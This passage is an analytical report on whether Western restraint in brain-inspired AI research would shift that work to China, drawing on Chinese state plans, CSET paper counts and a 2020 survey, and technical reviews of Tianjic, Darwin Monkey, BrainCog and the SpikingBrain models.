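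Several of China's leading scientists regard basic theory as the country's weak point. Hannas and Chang think this weakness hardly matters because "theory cannot be embargoed". That is a good argument against export controls on ideas, but a weaker one against the restraint that Byrnes practices, since no embargo is needed if researchers keep a theory to themselves or never work it out because their funding ended.

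### Brain programs in Japan, South Korea and Europe

The research could also move to countries other than China. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, paid for brain atlases and two large neuromorphic computers, in Manchester and Heidelberg. Japan began its Brain/MINDS project in 2014 to map the brain of the marmoset, a small monkey, largely in the hope of understanding psychiatric and neurological disease. South Korea announced a national brain initiative in 2016 that combined brain maps and medicine with some research related to AI. China stands out for how openly the state has backed one approach to AI, and Hannas and colleagues say it would be hard to find a more explicit endorsement of a scientific paradigm by any government. But Japan and South Korea also have strong laboratories, and scientists who lost American or European grants might well prefer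 to move there.

### Whether Beijing seeks general AI

Hannas and Chang take seriously the possibility that the Chinese program is aimed at general AI, or could reach it unintentionally. The 2017 plan's declared purpose is a "first-mover advantage" in AI, which they associate with a scenario familiar from writing on AI safety, in which a country with an early lead uses its AI to build better AI until nobody else can catch up. The plan also calls for breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence, and senior scientists have linked such work to general AI. Xu Bo, the director of the CAS Institute of Automation, has described autonomous evolution as a bridge from weak AI to general AI. Pu, Xu and four colleagues wrote of "the grand challenge of making a general AI" in the 2016 paper that set out the China Brain Project. On this reading, Beijing is trying several routes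 to general AI at once, including brain-inspired research.

The newest plan supports this reading more than the earlier ones did. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that the government, besides promising a brain-inspired general system, intends to explore development paths toward artificial general intelligence. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), the plan is the first consequential national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence.

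If Trivium China is right, however, the 2017 plan did not mention general AI, which weakens the case that it was the state's aim from the start. The clearest statements from those years came from scientists, many of whom depended on state funding and had reason to promise a great deal. "First-mover advantage" is also a common business term that a government could use about other industries, such as electric cars.

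Others see a policy centered on applications. The same plan expands "AI Plus", a program to spread AI through industry and scientific research, and Business Standard concludes that China isn't treating the next technology cycle as a race to build a single product. The plan's three headline targets for innovation fit this view, since none measures progress toward general AI. They cover spending on research and development, the number of valuable patents, and the digital industries' share of the economy, which should rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent by 2030. Tan Tieniu, a deputy head of CAS who co-wrote the 2016 paper with Pu, has said that most Chinese innovation in AI concerns applications, so he can be cited for either view.

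The stronger case is that applications are the main aim, because the plan's measurable targets are for applications. General AI is now also a stated goal, but so far a vague one. A government can hold both aims, and a five-year plan can include goals from many ministries.

The dispute affects whether the work would move to China, because the two aims would lead Beijing to value different research. If it mainly wants products, it has little reason to replace Western work on the theory of cortical learning, which may not lead to a product for decades. If it wants general AI and thinks the brain may be the way to get it, that theory is the research it would most need to do itself.

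### What the plans imply about displacement

China committed to brain-inspired AI research before any Western restraint. By 2018 it had a national project, an AI plan, dedicated funding codes and most of the 30 institutes, and during those years the United States and Europe were increasing their own brain research. Work China does under these commitments therefore isn't displaced from the West.

The plans and budgets reveal less about how Beijing would react to a Western cut, but the case Chinese scientists have made for their own projects offers some clues. In 2016 Zhang Xu and other leaders of the CAS atlas surveyed foreign brain-mapping projects, partly to justify their own. Later that year a group of Shanghai scientists, including Zhang, warned the country about similar programs abroad and asked for more state support. Scientists in any country make this argument, but Western restraint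 would make it harder to use in China, which would lower the displacement rate. But Pu and his colleagues point out that the CAS pilot of 2012 came before the comparable American, European and Japanese projects, so foreign competition can't have been the only motive.

Lack of money would do little to limit a Chinese response. China spends 2.8 percent of its economic output of more than 140 trillion yuan on research and development, or at least 3.9 trillion yuan a year. The full annual budget of the Chinese Institute for Brain Research is about 0.01 percent of that, so Beijing could pay for several more like it without giving up anything important. Finding people who can do original work on the cortex would be harder, unless a Western cut made some available.

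The planning calendar is not a great obstacle either, because officials would not have to wait for the next plan to respond to a Western cut. The current plan runs until 2030, but the government intends to launch some of its major projects for 2035 early and to experiment with prizes and payments after the fact.

The Chinese government's recent statements suggest it would not simply follow a Western example. In September 2026 its foreign ministry criticized calls to restrict AI development, and state-linked commentators portrayed American proposals for a slowdown as a move in the technology contest. Later that month Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the two countries had "more reasons to cooperate" on AI and should keep it under human control. These statements concerned advanced AI in general, and Chinese officials might see restraint in neuroscience differently or might not notice it.

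Growth that China has already planned could easily be mistaken for a response to Western restraint. The national target is to raise research spending by more than 7 percent a year after inflation, or at least 40 percent over five years. If brain-inspired AI keeps its share of that spending and project numbers grow in line with it, the 60 Chinese projects in the earlier example would become 84 by 2030. If the West dropped 40 of its projects in the meantime, many people would see the 24 additional Chinese projects and conclude that more than half of the lost work had moved to China, although the displacement rate would be zero.

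## What publication counts and surveys show about Chinese researchers

Published papers are a better guide than state plans to what Chinese scientists did, and the bylines show how often they worked with colleagues abroad. Most of the evidence specific to brain-inspired AI comes from CSET, which published a count of papers and a survey in 2020, and a second study of papers in 2023.

### Papers in Chinese, 2010 to 2019

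For the 2020 report, Hannas and colleagues searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, using keywords for brain-inspired AI, connectomics and brain-computer interfaces. They found about 22,000 documents. They discarded those that only touched on these subjects, checked the rest by hand, and kept papers whose main author worked primarily at a Chinese institution. The yearly totals include the following.

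| Subject | 2010 | 2013 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI | 8 | 32 | 58 | 102 | 80 | 112 |
| Connectomics | 64 | 104 | 80 | 105 | 84 | 79 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 53 | 70 | 78 | 67 | 96 | 112 |

Papers on brain-inspired AI increased fourteenfold. Hannas and colleagues connect the rise to the national push that began in 2016, but the number of papers had already grown sevenfold by 2015. It jumped in 2016, then took three years to reach a new high. New grants rarely produce papers within months, so part of the 2016 jump was probably existing work under a new name. Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist who assessed the research for the report, wrote that provincial institutes were happy to take the extra money and continue what they were already doing. She also described a core of scientists, mostly at the new institutes in Beijing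 and Shanghai, who really were trying to derive general principles of computing from brain data.

Hannas and colleagues then asked how many of the 561 papers on brain-inspired AI dealt with the field's hard problems. They listed ten topics, including episodic memory, planning, neuromorphic computing and continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones). They then took 2,191 keywords from the papers and assigned each to a topic where they could. By this method, 352 papers, or 63 percent, dealt with these problems.

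A paper's keywords show its topic but not whether it made progress. Ordinary computer-vision laboratories also study one of the ten topics, recognizing objects and scenes. Hannas and colleagues rightly conclude only that the Chinese program "is addressing, or at least appreciates" the hard goals. The other 209 papers were left out because their keywords were too general to sort, so they weren't necessarily less ambitious.

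The count also excludes papers that Chinese scientists published in English, which probably include much of their best work. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution Trend of Brain Science Research* that the Chinese-language literature on brain science is small and scattered because researchers in China publish most of their frontier work in international journals. The total of 112 papers in 2019 is therefore a poor measure of the field's size.

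### The 850 papers from 2018 to 2022

In the 2023 study, which included papers in English, CSET analysts set out to test whether Chinese scientists who said they were working toward general AI were actually doing so. They searched for a dozen topics, from spiking chips to common-sense reasoning and artificial emotion, and had an expert judge the results. They then looked for more papers by the same authors, in reference lists and in conference proceedings, and ended up with 850.

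CSET found Chinese research on every topic and concluded that the effort was genuine. Peking University had 153 papers, the CAS Institute of Automation 152, Tsinghua University 139 and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences 104. CSET reports that these four and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, with 39, account for 70 percent of the collection. That figure is the sum of the five totals, so it counts a paper twice if it has authors at two of the institutions. Such papers are likely because some researchers hold posts at more than one of them. Xu Bo, for example, directs the Institute of Automation and is also a dean at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Beijing clearly leads, but the five institutions' real share is probably below 70 percent.

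CSET also concluded that the research draws on a broad base of talent, because the papers had more than 2,000 authors. The analysts recorded 1,760 of them, but only 245 of those appeared on more than one paper, so the group of scientists who work on these problems year after year may be much smaller than the total.

Choosing papers by hand let the analysts remove thousands of routine studies on subjects such as self-driving cars and face recognition, but CSET acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the selection. The collection is good evidence that serious work exists, but not of how much of Chinese AI research it represents. CSET did not assemble an American collection in the same way, so the 850 papers can't be compared with a US figure. The difference between 561 and 850 papers isn't evidence of growth either, because the two studies used different methods.

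The broad definition of "brain-inspired" is a bigger problem for the restraint debate. CSET kept ordinary machine-learning papers if they aimed at humanlike abilities, even if their methods were not based on biology. But it removed neuroscience papers without a significant AI component, so the Shanghai Center for Brain Science and Brain-inspired Intelligence is missing from the collection. Byrnes's argument requires almost the opposite selection, which would include biological studies of cortical learning and exclude programs that plan well by conventional methods.

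Lists of institutes have the same weakness. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence among the organizations pursuing general AI through brain-inspired research, although the academy's Wudao 2.0 was a large model comparable to GPT-3.

### China's share of the world's papers

Other researchers have compared countries in fields that only partly overlap with brain-inspired AI. Zhang and colleagues counted articles on "brain science" in the Web of Science, an international index of journals. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), also part of CSET, counted English-language papers that combine AI with neuroscience. *Global Trends in Research of Brain‐Computer Interfaces in Neuroscience* covers brain-computer interfaces.

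| Subject | Years | Papers from China | Papers from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain science | 2013–2022 | 2,103 | 2,540 |
| AI combined with neuroscience | 2019–2024 | 2,839 | 2,868 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 2014–2023 | 704 | 682 |

China publishes about as many papers as the United States, and its output has been growing faster. It has led in brain science papers every year since 2020. Zhang and colleagues think China's influence lags behind its output because it has few highly cited scholars, and Chinese papers on interfaces are also cited relatively little on average. But the gap is small in ETO's figures, where Chinese papers average 22.8 citations and American papers 25.6. In a smaller set of papers that average around 100 citations each, 25 percent have authors in China and 24 percent have authors in the United States.

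These figures probably include little work on how the cortex learns. In ETO's count, India is well ahead of both countries with 3,993 papers, and the most prolific company is United Imaging Healthcare, a Chinese maker of medical scanners. Much of this literature probably uses AI to read brain scans, which does not make AI more like a brain. Zhang and colleagues found only 13,590 articles over 33 years, a small part of neuroscience, because they searched for the phrase "brain science". That phrase is a literal translation of the usual Chinese name for the field, so the search may have favored Chinese authors. The most productive researchers in their sample work largely on interfaces.

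China appears to be strong in neuromorphic chip research, but these sources don't give its exact share. ETO's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research* lists neuromorphic computing among the large and fast-growing areas of chip research. ETO's *Key trends in global semiconductor research* reports that, across all chip research, China published more papers from 2018 to 2023 than the next three countries combined and had authors on half of the most-cited papers. The Star's *Chinese universities are dominating global research on chips, US report says* (2025) reports that a Chinese university is in ETO's top ten for the area that includes neuromorphic devices.

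Tom's Hardware's *China doubles US research output on next-gen chips amid export bans* goes further, claiming that neuromorphic and light-based chips make up most of China's newer chip research. This is a second-hand trade press account, so it deserves less weight than ETO's own counts. But it plausibly suggests that China is pursuing these technologies because they fall outside current American export controls. If so, the chip restrictions already encourage Chinese work on neuromorphic hardware.

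### The survey of 49 researchers

Hannas and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey of Chinese scientists between January 5 and March 4, 2020. They invited 390 specialists in brain-inspired AI and 452 generalists, who worked in AI or neuroscience more broadly. Only 24 specialists and 25 generalists completed the 42 questions, a response rate of 5.8 percent. Reminders went out during the Spring Festival holiday, and the survey coincided with the first outbreak of COVID-19.

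The last column below shows the 95 percent confidence interval for each answer, calculated as if the respondents were a random sample.

| Answer | Share | Approximate number | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI will someday lead to general AI | 74% | 36 of 49 | 60–84% |
| Safety requires international agreements | 96% | 47 of 49 | 86–99% |
| Foreign collaboration is important to their research | 88% | 43 of 49 | 76–94% |
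| Weak basic research is an obstacle for China | 92% | 45 of 49 | 81–97% |
| Specialists who have foreign funding | 4% | 1 of 24 | 1–20% |

The respondents were not a random sample, and this matters more than their small number. About 94 percent of the people invited did not complete the survey. Scientists who answered an American university's survey probably have more foreign contacts than those who ignored the invitation, and may be more sympathetic to international agreements. The 88 and 96 percent figures are therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount. The complaint about basic research is easier to believe because the respondents were criticizing their own system, and leading Chinese scientists have made the same complaint elsewhere.

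The differences between specialists and generalists are too small to rely on. Among specialists, 83 percent expected brain-inspired AI to lead to general AI, against 64 percent of generalists, a difference of about four people. A third of specialists said there was no concern about AI safety in China, against 12 percent of generalists. Hannas and colleagues took this to mean that specialists worry less, but the question was about the level of concern in the country, not the respondent's own.

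The forecasts also deserve some skepticism. About 84 percent of respondents thought brain-inspired AI would have more impact over the next five years than competing approaches, but large language models, which are only loosely brain-inspired, had far more impact in that time. The answers about general AI are better evidence of what Chinese researchers hoped for in 2020 than of what the research will achieve.

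Still, some Chinese researchers in the field said in the survey that they wanted international safety agreements. The survey can't establish how common that view was or whether it has lasted.

### How much the work depends on the West

The effect of lost spillovers depends on how heavily Chinese research relies on Western science. Joint authorship, the easiest form of reliance to measure, is fairly low. Of the 850 papers in CSET's 2023 study, 66 had an author with an American affiliation and 18 had one with a British affiliation. The counts for all ten foreign locations add up to 122, so at most 14 percent of the papers had a recorded foreign affiliation. The University of California, Los Angeles, accounted for 28 affiliations, largely because Zhu Songchun ran a center there for 18 years, until 2020. He now directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

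CSET concluded that foreign contributions "support the research but are not its main drivers". This is probably right about who writes the papers, though the figures for foreign contributions are somewhat low because the analysts usually recorded only three authors per paper. Other studies agree. Zhang and colleagues give China a centrality (a measure of how often a country links others) of 0.06 in the network of joint papers, compared with 0.27 for the United States. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is an exception, with the highest centrality of any institution. CSET's *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* also judges by co-authorship and describes foreign input as "small and diminishing".

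But a team in Beijing can use a paper from Stanford without meeting anyone who worked on it. The interface study attributes China's success partly to its ability to compare its designs with foreign ones, which requires no foreign co-author. A better test would be how much Chinese papers cite Western work and how essential the cited results are. CSET lacked the resources to review all the bibliographies in its 2023 study, and Zhang and colleagues mapped collaboration between countries but not citations between them. The citation averages don't help either, because they only measure how much other scientists use Chinese papers.

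Indirect evidence suggests that Chinese researchers rely on Western ideas more than co-authorship figures show. Wang wrote in 2020 that China often takes the best working algorithms and makes them train faster, perform better or work in a new field. She thought advances in theory would take longer because they depend on basic research, the weakness that 92 percent of the survey's respondents named. If so, a published Western explanation of cortical learning would be especially valuable to Chinese laboratories, which could start engineering with it at once. Withholding it would probably set them back more than ending joint projects would. But this evidence is six years old, and Chinese papers have since come close to American ones in citations, so the reliance may have weakened.

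Hannas and colleagues reported in 2022 that the brain-inspired intelligence institute at Fudan University in Shanghai had access to data from the American Human Connectome Project and Britain's Biobank. Western governments could restrict that access, but brain scans show little about how neurons learn, so the loss would mainly affect research on other questions.

In the survey, 86 percent of respondents and 96 percent of specialists had studied or worked in another country. The 2020 report also profiles 20 leading Chinese scientists in the field, at least 14 of whom had studied or worked abroad, in Japan, Germany, Britain and Sweden as well as the United States. New restrictions would not undo this training. Tan Tieniu, for example, finished his research at the University of Reading in 1997, and scientists of his generation have since trained students of their own. Closing Western laboratories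 to Chinese students would therefore take years to have much effect, and some students would go to Japan or Singapore instead.

The Chinese state also recruits scientists who are already trained. A 2016 government catalogue of 129 fields for overseas recruitment listed brain-inspired computing third in its first category, behind core and applied mathematics. At one CAS brain laboratory, 17 of the 32 staff had come through talent programs. Since 2018, foreign scientists have been able to lead projects under the national AI program while holding a job abroad. China thus already recruits the kind of scientists who would lose Western grants, although pressure from American authorities has also led some to return.

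In the last case of the earlier worked example, the West halves its effort, and lost spillovers reduce China's yearly chance of discovery from 2 to 1.5 percent. If China's chance falls in proportion to the Western work it loses, a drop that large requires half of that chance to depend on Western research. If the dependence were only the 14 percent suggested by co-authorship, China's chance would fall to 1.86 percent, and the displacement rate would be −7 percent instead of −25 percent. The true dependence is probably higher than 14 percent, but these studies don't show that it reaches half.

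Chinese institutes could make up for a loss that small by hiring scientists who had lost Western grants. Withholding results while still paying the researchers avoids most of this problem, so it is more likely to slow Chinese work, provided the results stay secret. But scientists build their careers on publications, and some would leave for a country that let them publish. CSET also warns that when countries hide their research, rivals tend to assume the worst, as Americans did in the Cold War when they imagined a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. If China could no longer read Western work on the cortex, it might conclude that the West was close to a breakthrough and spend more to catch up.

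## What Chinese brain-inspired chips and models can do

The systems that Chinese laboratories have built are better evidence than counts of papers and institutes of whether the laboratories could do the research that the West might drop. Four of the best known are Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip, Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey computer, the BrainCog software platform and the SpikingBrain language models. All four took real engineering skill. But Byrnes's argument concerns the brain's learning algorithm, so it also matters how much their builders know about how the brain learns.

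### Tianjic and the riderless bicycle

Pei, Deng and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture* that progress toward general AI had suffered because its two approaches, one from computer science and one from neuroscience, needed different hardware. Tsinghua's engineers designed the Tianjic chip to solve this problem, with many small cores that can run either ordinary or spiking networks.

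Pei and colleagues demonstrated the chip by using a single one to control a riderless bicycle. It ran several models at once to detect and follow objects, respond to voice commands, avoid obstacles and keep the bicycle upright. *Combined Intelligence* (2021), an article from the University of California, Santa Barbara, calls the bicycle a proof of concept, which is a fairer description than the paper's title. Running different kinds of network side by side is useful in a robot, but it requires no new knowledge of how the brain learns.

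Tianjic was also partly an American project. The paper by Pei and colleagues has 24 authors. The second, Lei Deng, was a postdoctoral researcher in Yuan Xie's laboratory at Santa Barbara, and Xie is also an author. Another is Guoqi Li, apparently the scientist who now co-leads SpikingBrain.

### Darwin Monkey and why neuron counts mislead

Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey in 2025 and describes it as the first brain-inspired computer with more than two billion neurons on dedicated neuromorphic chips. The machine has 960 chips in 15 servers and uses about 2,000 watts, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Azernews, citing China's *Science and Technology Daily*. TechBriefly's *Zhejiang engineers build brain like computer with 960 chips* (2025) reports that each chip has more than 2.35 million neurons, which is consistent with the total.

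The previous record holder was Hala Point, which Intel built in 2024 for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Intel says it has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 chips. News reports compared Darwin Monkey's neuron count to a macaque's, just as Intel had earlier compared Hala Point's to an owl's.

Comparing neuron counts alone does not show what a brain-inspired system can do. Industry USA's *Intel Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic System to Enable More Sustainable AI*, a reprint of the company's announcement, likens Hala Point's capacity to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex. Some capuchins crack nuts with stones and owls do not, so something other than the number of neurons must account for the difference.

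China's Darwin Monkey has nearly twice as many neurons as the American Hala Point, but fewer synapses per neuron. Published figures give Darwin Monkey "more than 100 billion" synapses and Hala Point up to 128 billion, or about 50 per neuron in Darwin Monkey and 110 in Hala Point. A human brain has roughly a thousand times as many synapses as either machine.

An artificial neuron is also far simpler than a real one. It typically adds up incoming pulses, leaks a little charge over time and fires when the total passes a threshold. More importantly, a neuron count measures capacity, like the size of a computer's memory. Darwin Monkey would still have two billion neurons if engineers wired them at random, but it couldn't do anything useful. Its abilities depend on the strengths of the connections, which have to be learned or set. Its size is therefore no evidence that its builders know how the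 cortex learns.

TechBriefly reports the university's claim that the machine has generated content, reasoned logically and done mathematics. A list of tasks doesn't show how well the machine did them, or whether an ordinary computer would have done them better.

The intended uses are more relevant to the restraint debate. According to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*, the researchers hope that neuroscientists will use Darwin Monkey for simulations and that it will be a step toward general AI. Intel's announcement, by contrast, says that Hala Point is not for modeling the brain. Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* gives Hala Point's purpose as research on large-scale brain-based computing, including for the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. Scientists would need a theory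 of cortical learning before Darwin Monkey could help them test it at scale.

### BrainCog

BrainCog, a software toolkit from Zeng Yi's group at the CAS Institute of Automation, comes closest to the research that Byrnes would like done last. *BrainCog* (2022) describes ready-made parts for building spiking networks, including rules for plasticity (the strengthening and weakening of connections). Researchers can use the parts to model perception, learning, decisions, reasoning, movement and social cognition, or to simulate brains at several scales. The group has also combined these parts in an AI engine called BORN.

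The paper's stated aims are to decode the nature of biological intelligence and to create artificial intelligence, which is close to a definition of strong brain-inspired AI. A team with this software could test a new theory of cortical learning soon after hearing of it. But the team would still need a theory that works, and the known plasticity rules do not yet amount to one. Some of the group's work might even suit Byrnes, if its models of social cognition covered the hypothalamus and brainstem.

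### How SpikingBrain handles long texts

The SpikingBrain language models come from the same institute as BrainCog. Xu Bo, the institute's director, supervised them with Li. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). The team built both from Qwen2.5-7B, an already trained open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and replaced most of its attention mechanism, the part that draws on earlier words in a text.

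A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an ordinary model computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and averages their values, giving most weight to the closest matches:

*output = Σ exp(q·k) v / Σ exp(q·k)*

Because of the exponential, the model has to keep every key and value and repeat the comparison for each new token. A text of *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, or 8 trillion for four million tokens.

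Linear attention removes the exponential. The output becomes a sum of terms of the form (*q·k*)*v*, and since *q* is the same in all of them, the model can take it outside the sum. Everything else fits into one grid of numbers, *S*, which the model updates once per token:

*new S = old S + k × v*

*output = q × S*

*S* stays the same size however long the text gets, so a text twice as long takes twice the computation instead of four times as much. SpikingBrain also uses a gate that lets older material in *S* fade.

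The fixed-size summary that makes this saving possible also loses detail. To compensate, the 7-billion-parameter model alternates between layers with linear attention and layers that apply ordinary attention to roughly the last 4,000 tokens. This only partly solves the problem. When Pan and colleagues converted a smaller model in a similar way and tested whether it could retrieve a fact hidden in about 8,000 tokens, it scored 44 percent, compared with 98 percent for the model with full attention.

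### How its activations become spikes

Spiking is a separate step, and it applies to activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Pan and colleagues divide each activation *x* by a threshold *V* and round the result to a whole number:

*spike count = round(x / V)*, where *V* = (average size of the activations) / 3

Suppose the average size is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.2. An activation of 1.0 becomes 5, one of −0.4 becomes −2, and one of 0.05 becomes 0. A neuromorphic chip could then send each count as a series of pulses encoding it in binary. Five is 101 in binary, so the unit fires at the first time step, where a pulse is worth 1, and at the third, where it is worth 4. Minus two takes one negative pulse at the second step. Zero takes no pulses, so the chip can skip the calculation. In the smaller SpikingBrain model, an activation produces 1.13 spikes on average.

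These units have little in common with neurons. Pan and colleagues removed the leak of charge and merged the time steps during training, because the leak and separate time steps make large networks hard to train. The result is close to the rounding that engineers routinely use to shrink models. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call whole-number activations and spikes "mathematically isomorphic", meaning that either can be turned into the other without loss. Setting up the spikes for the 7-billion-parameter model took about an hour and a half on one graphics chip.

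The learning method is even less brain-like. SpikingBrain learned by gradient descent, as other language models do. Where spikes were present in training, the gradient calculation skipped the rounding step. So the project doesn't contain a new learning rule, the one thing Byrnes worries about.

### Data, scores and speed

The conversion used about 150 billion tokens of extra training, roughly 2 percent of what Pan and colleagues say a model needs when trained from scratch. That figure is accurate but understates the training behind the new model, because Qwen2.5 had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens and the new model inherited most of its knowledge. The later fine-tuning also used worked solutions distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model.

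Version 2.0, from April 2026, has 5 billion parameters. It was built from a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B, with only 14 billion extra tokens. Of its 36 layers, 26 use an improved linear attention that divides *S* into parts and updates only the most relevant ones. Nine others pick out relevant blocks of the earlier text and apply ordinary attention to those, and the last layer keeps full attention. Pan and colleagues chose the nine by replacing layers one at a time and seeing where the scores fell sharply, a sensible method that was not based on neuroscience.

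The table compares each converted model with the model it came from or that model's family.

| Test | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | SpikingBrain2.0-5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.8 | 74.2 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Everyday inference (HellaSwag) | 70.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 67.9 |
| School science (ARC-C) | 43.3 | 44.0 | 51.5 | 57.4 |

On general knowledge, SpikingBrain-7B is level with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 65.7. But every converted model in the table does worse than its ordinary counterpart, and the losses are larger on harder tasks. SpikingBrain-7B scored 43 on a test of following instructions, compared with 73 for Qwen2.5. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the reasoning version of SpikingBrain 2.0 scored 33 percent, rising to 47 percent after further training, compared with 77 percent for Qwen3's reasoning version. Pan and colleagues attribute the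 gap to a shortage of difficult training problems, and they may be right. Even the version with 76 billion parameters, which uses 12 billion of them per token, scored slightly lower on general knowledge than the 7-billion-parameter model it was built from.

The scores in the table are also for models running without spikes. Adding spikes lowers the 2025 models' scores by another one or two points on average, and version 2.0's by less than half a point.

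SpikingBrain gains speed on very long texts. The 7-billion-parameter model starts answering a million-token prompt 26.5 times sooner than Qwen2.5. The better-known figure, a hundredfold gain at four million tokens, is partly an extrapolation, because the team couldn't run Qwen2.5 on a text that long. At 32,000 tokens on a single chip, SpikingBrain was slightly slower than Qwen2.5 in one software framework and faster in another.

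None of this speed comes from the spikes. Pan and colleagues tested each component separately on a smaller model with 128,000 tokens of input. The new attention cut the wait from 12.6 seconds to 4.7 seconds, and the spikes made no difference on ordinary graphics chips.

Spikes are supposed to save energy, but only on hardware that few people have. The 2025 paper estimates that spiking arithmetic would use 85 percent less energy than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, but acknowledges that this leaves out the chip's control circuits and assumes ideal memory access. For version 2.0, the team simulated a circuit, which drew 46.5 percent less power than an 8-bit one at the higher of two clock speeds. This is more realistic, but power is energy per second, and the spiking circuit may take longer to produce an answer because it takes in each number over several steps. Without a matching figure for speed,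 we can't tell how much energy it would save per answer.

### Strong or weak, Chinese or Western

Only some of the four systems are clearly strong brain-inspired AI, the kind that models what neurons compute.

| System | Level | What it could add to a search for the cortical algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Tianjic | Strong when it runs spiking models | Efficient hardware |
| Darwin Monkey | Strong | Large simulations |
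| BrainCog | Strong | Software for testing learning rules |
| SpikingBrain | Mostly weak | Experience with training large models |

SpikingBrain is the hardest to classify. Most of the model is brain-inspired only in the weak sense, because its algorithms came from machine learning. It does use spikes, which Hannas and colleagues expected to be part of strong brain-inspired AI. Pan and colleagues also liken linear attention to human memory, which compresses what it stores, and the attention in version 2.0 to interactions between the hippocampus and the cortex, but they are comparing finished algorithms with the brain. If a funder or regulator used spikes as the test for dangerous research, the test would flag SpikingBrain but not a biological study of how the cortex learns.

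Many of the ideas in SpikingBrain first appeared in Western papers, as its citations show. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the standard design for language models, in 2017. Katharopoulos and colleagues, most of them in Switzerland, published linear attention in 2020, and a group largely at MIT developed the gated version that SpikingBrain uses. American researchers also published early forms of attention over a limited window and a method for converting a trained transformer into a model that needs less computation. The theory of spiking networks draws heavily on a 1997 paper by Wolfgang Maass in Austria.

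A larger share of version 2.0 is Chinese. The attention mechanism that selects blocks of text comes from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and the improved linear attention comes from earlier work by Pan's team. Version 2.0 is built on Chinese Qwen models, and its spike coding is also largely Chinese.

In hardware, too, Western work either preceded the Chinese work or contributed directly to it. Intel described its first Loihi chip in 2018, a year before Tianjic, and its Hala Point system preceded Darwin Monkey by 16 months. China Daily reports that the Institute of Automation worked with Swiss scientists to develop Speck, a chip that uses 0.42 milliwatts at rest.

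SpikingBrain's use of Western results is only weak evidence that withholding such results would slow China down, because the borrowed results were about making language models run more efficiently. A policy that withheld findings about the cortex would still have allowed nearly all of those papers to be published.

### Whether export controls push China toward the brain

SpikingBrain offers a test of whether American chip restrictions push China toward brain-inspired methods. Press coverage linked the model to the restrictions. The Independent mentioned them as tightening in its coverage of the model, and Notebookcheck, a technology site, said they made the model's use of Chinese chips especially important. CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, called the model a significant step for a self-sufficient AI ecosystem.

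The developers are more reserved. In the 2025 paper, Pan and colleagues say they want to get high performance from limited resources and to show that large models can run on chips other than Nvidia's, but they don't mention export controls. Xu told China Daily that the model "opens up a non-Transformer technical path" and might inspire chips that use less power. The developers' silence on export controls is weak evidence about their motives, since scientists who publish abroad have reasons to avoid the subject.

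Their choice of hardware is more informative. They trained the first models on hundreds of C550 graphics chips from MetaX, a Chinese company with two co-authors on the paper. One training run lasted more than two weeks without interruption. The chips reached 23.4 percent of their theoretical speed, close to the 25.8 percent that the team measured on Nvidia's A800. In another test, a C550 processed text at 77 to 93 percent of the rate of an Nvidia A100. The team had to use old versions of standard software and do a good deal of rewriting to get these results, so much of the project was work on making Chinese chips usable, which is unrelated to brain-inspired design.

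The SpikingBrain team still used Nvidia chips. CGTN reported that the model was trained and run entirely on MetaX chips, but the headline speed tests used as many as 128 Nvidia H100s. Pan and colleagues put the training compute for version 2.0 at fewer than 7,000 Nvidia A100 hours, or about nine days on 32 chips. Washington restricted sales of both chips to China in 2022. The use of A100s for the second version suggests that escaping those restrictions was not SpikingBrain's main purpose.

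The dates don't fit well either. Brain-inspired research entered the national science plan in 2016 and Tianjic appeared in 2019, both before the 2022 restrictions. Laboratories with plenty of chips also take similar shortcuts. The hybrid models that Pan and colleagues cite include some from Google DeepMind and Nvidia. SpikingBrain still depends on heavy computing, because someone has to train an ordinary model before it can be converted.

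Export controls therefore explain the use of MetaX chips better than they explain the interest in brains. The controls may matter more for neuromorphic hardware. The team designed its simulated spiking circuit for 28-nanometer manufacturing, an old process, and a chip that performed well at that size would suit a country that can't buy the newest equipment. But Pan and colleagues say neuromorphic hardware is not widely available, and they offer a version of SpikingBrain for ordinary graphics chips.

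### Whether these groups could take over

If the West stopped building neuromorphic chips or more efficient language models, these groups could immediately take over much of the work because they already do it. But the restraint Byrnes has in mind applies to research on the cortex's learning algorithm. These groups are less prepared for that research, which requires people who can record from living neural circuits and develop a theory from the recordings. The Tianjic and SpikingBrain papers and the published accounts of Darwin Monkey don't report a new theory of this kind.

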